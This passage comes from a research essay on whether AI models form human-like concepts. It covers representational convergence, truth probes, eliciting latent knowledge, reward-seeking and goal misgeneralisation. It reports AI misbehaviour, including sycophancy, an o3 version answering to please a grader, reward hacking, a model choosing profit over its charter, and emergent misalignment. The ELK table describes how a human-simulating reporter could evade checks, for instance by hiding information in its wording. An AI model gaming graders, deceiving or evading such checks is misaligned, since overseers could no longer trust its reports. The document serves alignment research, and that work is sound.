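To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples so that captions no longer matched their pictures, then recomputed the best score across layers. They repeated this many times to find a threshold T that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. They then rescaled each real score S to (S − T)/(1 − T), or to zero if S was below T. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.6 became 0.2.

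Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap between lists of nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise describes the link between performance and similarity as limited to nearest-neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which things are near which, but not on the overall arrangement or the distances, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

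This criticism largely doesn't apply to Park's results. Park compared lists of 256 numbers for about 4,500 cities, taken from the same layer of each network, so chance alone would give a CKA of only about 0.05.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that the Aristotelian analysis had mixed up two questions, because neighbour lists are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that ignores exact distances. It takes the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 examples into one network for each model, then counts how many links two models share. After the same correction, this overlap was still significant for all 204 pairs of models and generally grew with model size.

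They then gave a shared link less weight if its length differed between the two models. At a setting where a 10% difference cuts a link's weight to about 39%, the global score fell to 35% of its original value and the neighbour score to 39%. At a setting ten times stricter, both scores fell to less than 6% of their original values and also grew less with model size.

Both groups find that models agree much more about which examples are related than about how far apart they are. They disagree about whether the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The new measure is weaker evidence of this wider agreement than it seems, because the shortest set of links always includes the link from each example to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the set. This may partly explain why the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

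Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, raised a different doubt. They gave 14 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and compared the models with one another. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, but untrained models with random weights scored 0.864. Training therefore made these models less alike, the opposite of what we would expect from the Platonic hypothesis.

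Usama and Chang used CKA without Gröger and colleagues' correction, so chance similarity probably inflates both figures. But the overlap of nearest neighbours was also higher in the untrained models (0.592 compared with 0.435), and chance would give less than 0.01. More likely, similar networks given the same text represent similar strings in similar ways even before training. Shuffling wouldn't correct for this, because the similarity depends on which text each network receives.

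High similarity between two language models is little evidence of what they learned unless researchers compare it with the similarity between untrained ones. Comparing language models with vision models is a better test of learned convergence, because captions and pixels have no superficial resemblance. The two kinds of model still agree to a modest extent about which items are most similar, and that agreement is hard to dismiss.

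### Are the shared concepts like people's?

Colour is one case where models trained in different ways agree with people. Huh and colleagues reproduced Abdou and colleagues' finding that language models arrange colours much as people perceive them. They also got roughly the same arrangement from photographs by measuring which colours tend to occur near each other.

Text may be a poorer source of other knowledge that people get through their bodies. Psychologists ask people to rate how strongly they associate a word with seeing, touching or moving a part of the body. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites work by Xu and colleagues suggesting that language models may struggle to rate single words this way. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) see Xu and colleagues' approach as a way to separate the contributions of language and the senses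 to human concepts.

The result supports Harman's view that a concept like *red* involves perception as well as inference. But Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on some of the human ratings substantially improved the models' other ratings. Perhaps the models had already learned much of the relevant information from text without using it in their ratings. The human ratings could also have supplied what the text lacked.

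Researchers also compare models with people using brain scans. They have people read or listen to a passage, give the same passage to a model, and fit a formula that predicts brain activity from the model's internal activity. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 such studies to see whether the factors that supposedly make models converge also make them more like brains. They concluded that the evidence supports the Platonic hypothesis, but the individual results are mixed.

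One group compared 25 models and found that training on many kinds of instructions improved the match with brain activity by an average of 6%. Another group found no significant benefit from such training after taking model size into account. Several studies found that larger models predicted brain activity better, but when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size, the larger models' advantage shrank or reversed. Larger models represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which gives the formula for predicting brain activity more to work with, whether or not the model has learned anything. When Meek and colleagues trained models further on moral reasoning, the match with brain activity didn't consistently improve.

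Even a good prediction would show only that the model's activity contains information related to the brain's. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says the extent of the correspondence between artificial and biological networks is controversial.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

When models trained on similar data agree, they don't confirm one another independently, much as several newspapers printing the same agency report don't independently confirm it. The models' agreement is evidence that they have the human concept only to the extent that they would have been less likely to agree on a wrong one.

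Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that two models' concept of a pedestrian matches ours, and that the models would agree with each other 95% of the time if it did. If it didn't, models that learned from unrelated data might still agree 5% of the time because they shared the same wrong concept, so agreement would raise our confidence from 50% to 95%. But if both models learned from data in which pedestrians and red lights appear together, they might share a wrong concept 80% of the time, and agreement would raise our confidence only to 54%.

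Usama and Chang found that language models do resemble one another when they are wrong. Their similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. The measure alone is unlikely to explain this difference, because the two groups contained similar numbers of problems and comparing nearest neighbours gave the same pattern. In mathematics, however, the models were more similar on the easy problems. Usama and Chang suggest this is because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, but several ways to reach a correct answer about science or common sense.

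They also found that the information the models share may have little effect on their answers. A probe trained to predict from one model's activity whether its answer would be correct was right 66% of the time on other models, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers removed the activity that the probe relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% in a larger test. This is weak evidence because the probe did only slightly better than guessing, but it illustrates how models could converge on a concept that doesn't affect what they do.

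Developers' choices can also make models alike. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often set out to imitate human reasoning, which could make models converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also expect convergence only among systems that perform well on many tasks, because a specialised system may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

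Finally, these measures compare how systems arrange examples, but matching a human concept also requires drawing its boundary in the right place. Two models could place a bicycle, an electric scooter and a motorcycle at the same distances from one another, while only one model counts the scooter as a motor vehicle. Their CKA on these examples would be 1, even though at most one of them shares our concept of a motor vehicle.

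## Do consistency requirements single out a model's concept of truth?

Truth is a good test of whether a rich inferential role fixes a concept, because we know much of its role exactly. If a statement is true, its negation is false. "A and B" is true if both parts are true, and false otherwise. Nobody has rules this precise for *pedestrian* or *harm*. So if engineers can find any concept inside a network by its role alone, truth should be one of the easiest to find. Finding it would also be useful, because a model's output can be false even when its internal activity contains the right answer.

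### How contrast-consistent search works

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth in a model's internal activity using only truth's logical properties. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes yes-or-no questions without answers and turns each into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then records the model's internal activity for each text. To remove the most obvious difference, which comes from the last word, CCS subtracts the average activity for all the "Yes" texts from the activity for each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

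It then trains a probe that gives each text a probability of being true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, the loss for a question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first part of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second part is zero when either probability is 0. Without the second part, a probe could assign 0.5 to every statement and have no loss. With it, that probe has a loss of 0.25 per question, while a probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.05.

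Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than truth would behave like this. On ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions in the prompt to mislead a model called UnifiedQA, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

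### Counting the consistent assignments

These results suggest that CCS found something close to truth, but the loss can't be the whole reason. A question has zero loss if the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0, or the other way round. That makes two options per question, so n questions have 2ⁿ assignments with zero loss. Most of the training sets contained 600 questions, which allow more than 10¹⁸⁰ assignments. A simple probe can't always produce every one of them, but it can produce almost any if the model represents each text with several thousand numbers and there are only a few hundred questions.

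One of the wrong assignments labels every true statement false and every false statement true. A statement and its negation still get opposite labels, so the loss doesn't change. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe under both labellings and reported the better result. They also noted that conjunctions could in principle show which labelling is correct. "Cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" is false because its second part is false. Swapping the labels makes the conjunction true and its first part false, which breaks the rule that a conjunction is true only if both its parts are true.

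The rule for "and" excludes much more than this exchange. Ten simple statements and the 45 conjunctions of two of them form 55 pairs with their negations. Checking only negation allows about 36 quadrillion assignments of true and false to these statements, and adding the rule for "and" reduces that to 1,024.

But 1,024 is 2¹⁰, the number of ways to label the ten simple statements. However we label those, we can label their negations and conjunctions consistently. Adding rules for "or" and "if", or longer conjunctions, wouldn't exclude any more assignments, because the labels of these complex statements also follow from the labels of the simple ones. In the same way, the answers to some of the tasks about the three lamps followed from the number of lamps that were on. In general, n independent statements allow 2ⁿ consistent assignments, however many logical combinations of them we add.

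Consistency requirements rule out some ways of labeling statements true or false when the statements aren't independent. For example, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" can't both be true, which excludes one of the four ways to label them. Enough connections of this kind could exclude most labelings. But the claims in a careful novel or a thorough conspiracy theory also meet these requirements, even when they are false. Logic determines how the truth of complex statements depends on the truth of simple ones, but not which simple statements are true.

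### What the search finds instead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, some probe has zero CCS loss. For example, a probe can track whether a question has an even number of words by giving "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when it does, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. They also proved that one can turn any imperfect probe into a probe for any other feature without changing its loss, at least under a slightly corrected formula.

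The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues gave the language model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. Many of the CCS probes then perfectly distinguished texts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

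In another test, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. This result is less damaging than the one with random words, because the prompt also described Alice as an expert with whom everyone agrees. A reader who believed that would have some reason to answer as she does. But in a third test, the prompt described only Alice's general attitude, from which a reader could infer her answers about companies. Almost half of the probes still gave her answers on those questions.

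Farquhar and colleagues think CCS did well in the original tests because it finds whichever feature is most prominent in the model's activity, and in those tests the right answer was often prominent. A comparison with principal component analysis supports this. That method finds the direction in which the differences between the "Yes" and "No" texts vary most. It has no consistency loss, yet it was about 97% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' own experiments. So the paired texts probably contributed more to CCS's success than the loss did.

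Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann also criticised truth probes, examining ones that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on statements labelled true or false. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) reports that these probes lost roughly 20% of their accuracy when the statements contained a "not". Although the probes were trained on correct labels, they lacked the simplest part of truth's inferential role, which is that negating a statement reverses its truth value.

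Later work shows that this failure depends on which layer of the model is probed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of a 32-layer model on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means it ranked every false statement above every true one. At layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same form but scored about 0 on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". A probe that tracked only whether the city and the country belong together would produce these scores. In the middle layers, the probes scored well on both forms.

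### Does training on more kinds of truth help?

If a probe picks up the wrong feature, adding statements that have that feature but are false, or lack it but are true, should help. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that truth probes often work on topics they weren't trained on. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecks their results against a simple program that uses only the wording of the statements. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another correctly classified statements about Spanish translations 97% of the time, compared with 49% for the program, so wording can't explain their accuracy.

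However, probes trained only on "larger than" statements did badly on "smaller than" statements. They were right 7% of the time in a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% of the time in one with 70 billion. The smaller model's probe may have detected whether the first number was larger, which is the case in every true "larger than" statement and every false "smaller than" statement. Training on both kinds of statement rules out a probe that detects only this.

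It is less clear how well truth probes transfer between datasets. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, but that training on more than 40 datasets made them work well across tasks. Azizian and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2025. They trained probes on seven sets of questions, covering general knowledge, biology and mathematics, to detect whether a model's answer was correct. The probes transferred between similar sets of general questions but mostly failed elsewhere. Training on six sets and testing on the seventh didn't solve the problem, and no weighted sum of the six separate probes worked as well as a probe trained on the seventh set.

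Azizian and colleagues explain this by the probes' directions. A probe defines a direction in the space of the model's activity, and the cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Most of the cosines they measured were below 0.5, which is a loose standard for "orthogonal" because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found no cosine above 0.31 across three question sets and five models.

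Ying and colleagues showed that the ordinary cosine is a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer. A large model may represent a statement with 8,192 numbers, but in their data almost all the variation lay in fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ greatly in the other directions and still classify every statement the same way. When Ying and colleagues weighted each direction by how much the data varied along it, the adjusted cosine accounted for 98% of the differences in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

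Their probes transferred well between five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, events in fiction and ethics. They did little better than chance, at about 0.55, on two kinds of lying. One was sycophancy, in which a model changed its answer after a user who claimed expertise gave a different one. The other came from telling a model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each.

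This is good evidence that some direction separates truth from falsehood across all these cases. But the researchers had included every kind of case in the training. Azizian and colleagues ran a harder test by leaving one kind out, and Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may escape even a broadly trained probe. The two studies also looked for somewhat different things, the truth of a statement in the prompt and the correctness of the answer the model has just given. A probe for the second could work by detecting hesitation. The sycophancy cases are also hard to classify, because a model that defers to a claimed expert might have changed its estimate of the answer instead of lying.

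The difficulty of checking a statement also affects how well truth probes work. Poulis and colleagues found that the probes worked best when the model only had to recall a fact, and were much less reliable when it had to keep count of several cities or calculate in steps.

A probe that works everywhere may still find a feature that has little effect in the model. Ying and colleagues found that pushing a model's activity along most directions specific to one kind of truth made it slightly better at preferring correct answers to factual questions, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse. The effects were small, but they suggest that the general direction matched the truth of statements without guiding the model's answers. It might help monitor a model's statements but not control them.

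### Labels that predict one another

CCS doesn't require one question's label to have anything to do with another's. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added such a requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels a set of examples so that a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. For a set of labelled examples D, the score is

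U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions),

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, P is the model's probability and α sets the balance between the two parts. Two different answers to one sum can't both be correct, for instance, so labelling both "true" counts as a contradiction.

Suppose the model has to label four claims as true or false: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Checking for contradictions leaves four ways to label them. If the model is given "honesty is more harmless than lying" labelled as true, it will predict that the claim favouring correct code is also true, so labels that fit this pattern score highest.

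No computer could try every labelling of thousands of examples. ICM starts with about eight random labels and then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, which helps it escape from a bad start. The researchers then fine-tuned models on the finished labels. These are the percentages they got right on new examples, next to models trained on labels from people or answer keys, and to CCS:

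| Task | ICM | Supplied labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to maths problems | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |

The requirement that labels predict one another excludes nearly all of the 2ⁿ assignments, since random labels form no pattern that a model could continue. This requirement matters more than logical consistency. Without the check for contradictions, the results on misconceptions got only moderately worse, though on the replies the method nearly always gave every example the same label. The labels are also the words "True" and "False", and the model's pretraining on their ordinary use weighs against swapping them. Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether the first two benchmarks had appeared in the models' pretraining data.

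Consistency requirements still allow any labelling that follows a concept the model readily applies to the examples. To show the limits of ICM, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun. They asked for the better poem in each pair without revealing this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. Labels based on the sun would have been perfectly consistent, but so would labels based on the quality of the verse, and the model had no reason to choose the sun. Truth is usually a more natural choice, but ICM finds it only if it is salient to the model, and it is salient because the model learned from people who cared about it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) therefore classes such methods as semi-supervised over the whole of training.

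Other concepts can be more salient than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and several other methods, including one related to ICM that needs less compute. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem. They lost less than five when the prompt contained unusual punctuation. When the researchers asked which political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

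The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments as about arithmetic. A method that assumes every statement is either true or false will also sort value judgments into true and false, and users can't tell from its confidence that it has switched to another concept. In real use, nobody would have the correct labels needed to detect the switch.

### Truth and what people would believe

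Some rivals to truth are much harder to rule out than bananas or political leanings. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if the AI takes certain actions. People choose the actions whose forecasts look good. But a thief might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera, and the forecast would look just as good. The predictor may well represent the theft internally, since forecasting the camera's view required working out what would happen.

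So the engineers train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. At least two reporters would do perfectly:

- The *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each position in the room, the translator checks whether any position inside the vault contains the diamond.
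- The *human simulator* takes the forecast video and the planned actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

The two reporters give the same answers wherever people's beliefs are correct, as in the training cases, and give different answers when a plan would fool people. If the people who label the training cases make a mistake, training even favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake.

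Logical consistency can't separate truth from what a careful person would believe. Such a person's beliefs obey the rules for "not" and "and", and together they describe one world. They form one of the 2ⁿ consistent assignments of truth values, and unlike most of the others, this one is simple, salient and easy to predict from examples.

The evidence from existing models is mixed on which of the two a method will find. ICM did well on common misconceptions, where popular belief and truth differ, though the people who wrote the benchmark knew the right answers. It also guessed the gender of a blog post's author correctly 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators, so it didn't just reproduce human judgment on that task. The tests with Alice and with the agreeable character went the other way. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found almost perpendicular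 directions for truth and for what people of a past era believed. This suggests that models can represent both, although Ying and colleagues' results make the angle between directions weak evidence.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, stated the problem as a theorem. Suppose that whoever evaluates the answers is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation. Then a training method that treats all equally successful systems alike may produce a system that simulates the evaluator. The theorem doesn't show that this outcome is likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the system or prefer one kind of reporter to another. But it also assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which makes honest reporting easier than it might really be.

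In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the vault problem, offered prizes for ways to favour the direct translator, and received 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* pairs the main ideas with ways in which they could fail:

| Added check | Why it might expose a human simulator | How a human simulator could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal activity | It gives the same answer whenever the video is the same | It uses that activity as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider |
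| Penalise sudden changes of answer between similar situations | Its answer flips once a thief's screen goes up too fast for the camera to catch | The predictor's own representation may jump, so that the translator's answers do too |
| Reward answers that help a second AI | True answers carry information about hidden events | It hides information in its wording, or in answers that people can't check |
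| Penalise reading many parts of the predictor | It needs the parts that describe the video | Working out what people will believe sometimes takes fewer parts than working out what is true |

These are worst cases, and the center's rules required only that a failure be possible. Each check might still work on a real system, but only if the predictor represents the world in a convenient way. Some checks could also hurt an honest reporter. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding a single "not" barely changes its internal state but greatly changes what it represents, so penalising sudden changes would penalise an honest reporter. A reporter that could read only a small, fixed part of the predictor might be unable to answer most questions.

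A more direct check is to stage thefts that the main camera misses and a hidden second camera records. The engineers then know the right answer in cases where a person watching the main camera would be wrong, so a reporter that simulates this person fails. The check requires extra equipment and staged thefts, and a reporter that simulates someone watching both cameras would still pass. Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough AI might find plans that fool them all.

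*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good the oversight is in each case, and later asking it for the answers an ideal evaluator would approve. A human simulator that accounted for the evaluator's limits would then have to give better answers as those limits shrank. This works only if the model generalizes correctly to a quality of oversight that none of its training examples had.

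## Does broad training make an AI's value concepts safer to rely on?

Harm and helpfulness have no rules as exact as those for "not" and "and", so developers teach them mostly by example. They train a model on many situations, score what it does in each, and hope it will judge well in situations nobody scored. Training on more kinds of situations should help, as training on more tasks does, because each one can expose a wrong concept. But it could also do damage if the scores are systematically wrong.

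### The case for more situations

A model that learned "harmful" only from examples about weapons could score perfectly on them with the concept *mentions a weapon*. That concept fails on examples about poison or blackmail, so training on a wide range of situations should catch most simple errors like this one.

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested how far such training generalizes. They wrote realistic conversations that call for traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, and mixed a small share of them into a model's reinforcement learning. The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests than a model trained without them from the same starting point and with the same amount of computation. The tests covered areas including deception,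 harmful advice and reward hacking (getting a high score by a trick, such as passing a coding test without solving the problem). The model improved on tests unrelated to health even when all the extra conversations were about health, and it improved on health when they left out health and science.

The tests overlap, so the 44 improvements are not 44 independent pieces of evidence. We would expect transfer between subjects if the model uses one concept of honesty for both diagnoses and contracts. But a model that had learned what graders reward would also improve across subjects, since graders score these tests too. Jagadeesh and colleagues included tests with other kinds of grading. This makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because different graders can reward the same things.

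### Concepts that any learner would need

John Wentworth has a more ambitious argument that broad training makes an AI's value concepts safer to rely on. He thinks the world contains natural abstractions, which are concepts that a wide variety of minds would arrive at because of how the world is structured. If *harm* were one of them, training wouldn't have to exclude every rival concept one by one.

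Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Let Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂, with possibly quite different latents. The theorem has three conditions:

- *Agreement:* Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
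- *Mediation:* for someone who knows the latent, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. Both Alice's latent and Bob's must meet this condition.
- *Redundancy:* either observation on its own is enough to work out Alice's latent.

If all three hold, Bob's latent determines Alice's, whatever latent Bob uses, and Alice's is called a *natural latent*. Anything that each observation reveals on its own is information they share. Bob's latent must contain all the shared information, because otherwise the observations would still be correlated for someone who knew his latent. The guarantee also requires redundancy. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if she could work out her latent from either one alone.

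Temperature is a good example. We can determine the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from either of two widely separated samples, and once we know it, we can't learn anything more about one sample from the other. Any model that explains why the samples are alike must therefore contain the temperature in some form. The bias of a loaded die is different because we can't determine it from a single roll, even though it explains why the rolls tend to come out alike.

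The theorem allows small departures from its conditions, but natural latents don't always exist, and value concepts look like poor candidates. A broken leg might come close to being one, because the X-ray, the limp and the patient's story each reveal it. But they don't each reveal whether somebody *harmed* the patient. A surgeon may break a badly healed leg to reset it, with the patient's consent, which is recorded on a form but doesn't show on the X-ray. Harm therefore fails the redundancy condition for these observations. Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem guarantees only that Bob's model contains the information, not that Bob acts on it.

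People's verdicts are also observations, but a natural latent found in them may not be *harm* or *good* if the raters share a bias. Suppose two raters judge the same replies to patients and mostly agree, but both overrate soothing replies. Their verdicts aren't independent even once we know which reply was better for the patient, because the raters tend to make the same mistakes. The concept that does meet the conditions is closer to *what raters like these approve of*.

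### When raters make the same mistakes

This is the main argument for no, and one can put rough numbers on it. Let the raters choose the reply that is better for the patient in 98 of 100 comparisons, and a soothing but wrong reply in the other two. A learner that uses *better for the patient* must treat those two choices as random slips. If it allows for slips in 2% of cases, it gives the whole set of choices a probability of

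0.98⁹⁸ × 0.02² ≈ 1/18,000.

A learner that uses *what raters approve of* predicts every choice, including the mistakes, giving them a probability of 1. After 100 comparisons, the evidence favours this concept over *better for the patient* by about 18,000 to 1, and after 200 by more than 300 million to 1. A learner might start with a preference for *better for the patient*, perhaps because it is simpler, but enough data of the same kind will overcome any fixed preference.

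This happens only because the raters' mistakes follow a pattern. If the mistakes were random, no concept could predict them, and *approval* would have no advantage. Gradient descent doesn't compare two hypotheses this way, but predicting the mistakes does lower the loss.

Something like this has already happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. An angry forum post, *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, traces GPT-4o's notorious flattery to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made the flattery worse.

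Usually we can't tell from a model's behaviour whether it tracks approval, because approval and good conduct mostly go together. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to pull them apart. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents about the grader, which is whatever scores the model's outputs. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding style and the developer prefers its opposite. In the second copy's documents, they have each other's preferences. Then

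grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy does).

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both parties and negative for one that sided with the developer. As a check, the researchers measured a model that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. Its gap was 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

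They then measured successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a long run of reinforcement learning. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while preferences between the other parties, such as users and developers, stayed fairly close to zero. The late version's honesty also depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, much more than the early version's did. In one case, a user asked a late version for a random odd number, a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. This run trained for capability without any safety training, and adding some might have changed the outcome. Still, more training brought this system closer to *what gets rewarded*.

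### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level were never separate goals. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

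The training levels were already varied, and a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), followed the same procedure with 100,000 of them, but the coin's placement never varied. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the levels, the agents became much better at going for it, and doing so more often helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level found coins anywhere.

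No general rule follows about how much variety is enough. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agents learned to rely on its location. They stopped doing so only when the cheese was spread over quite a large region during training. In another maze, the reward was always a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. The color and the shape had always appeared together in training, so nothing in the training made either choice wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem about goals that training leaves ambiguous, as it did here, which is similar to their theorem about simulating an evaluator.

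Newer methods try to get more out of the rare informative levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) selects training levels by regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible score. An agent that runs to the wall has high regret on levels with the coin in an unusual place, so those levels come up more often. The agent in *CoinRun* instead kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about rewards there.

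The problem is harder with values than in CoinRun because the informative cases are those in which raters approve of the wrong thing. In CoinRun, the researchers always rewarded the coin, including in the 2% of levels where it had moved. If they had rewarded the agent in those levels for reaching the wall, they would have taught it to go to the wall.

### Knowing the charter and choosing the profit

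A recent experiment with language models had much the same structure. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), by Baines, Bostock and colleagues, a model had to choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. The researchers first trained it on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the ship the charter required was also the most profitable. When they tested the model on cases where charter and profit conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

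They repeated the fine-tuning, but this time the dispatcher broke the charter to make more money in 164 of the examples, or 2%. The model now followed the charter in only 13% of the conflicts. Its 190 million tokens of documents had influenced it strongly when the fine-tuning examples fit either motive, but had little influence once a few examples showed the dispatcher choosing money over the charter.

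Asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change. Both versions knew the rules about equally well and claimed about equally often to prefer following rules to making a profit. In a further test with reinforcement learning, a model that reasoned in writing before answering had the concept of what the charter required but did not let it guide the final choice. It sometimes quoted the charter word for word, used it to narrow down the options, and then chose the most profitable ship anyway.

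A model's concept of *harm* could likewise match the human one, and the model could still put something else ahead of avoiding harm. Baines and colleagues varied how much a model had to give up to follow the charter. The original model followed it at about the same rate even when it had to give up much more, but the version with 2% conflicting examples followed it less often as the sacrifice grew.

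### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Training can teach too little, but fine-tuning can also teach much more than its examples contain. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. When the training requests asked for the same insecure code for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

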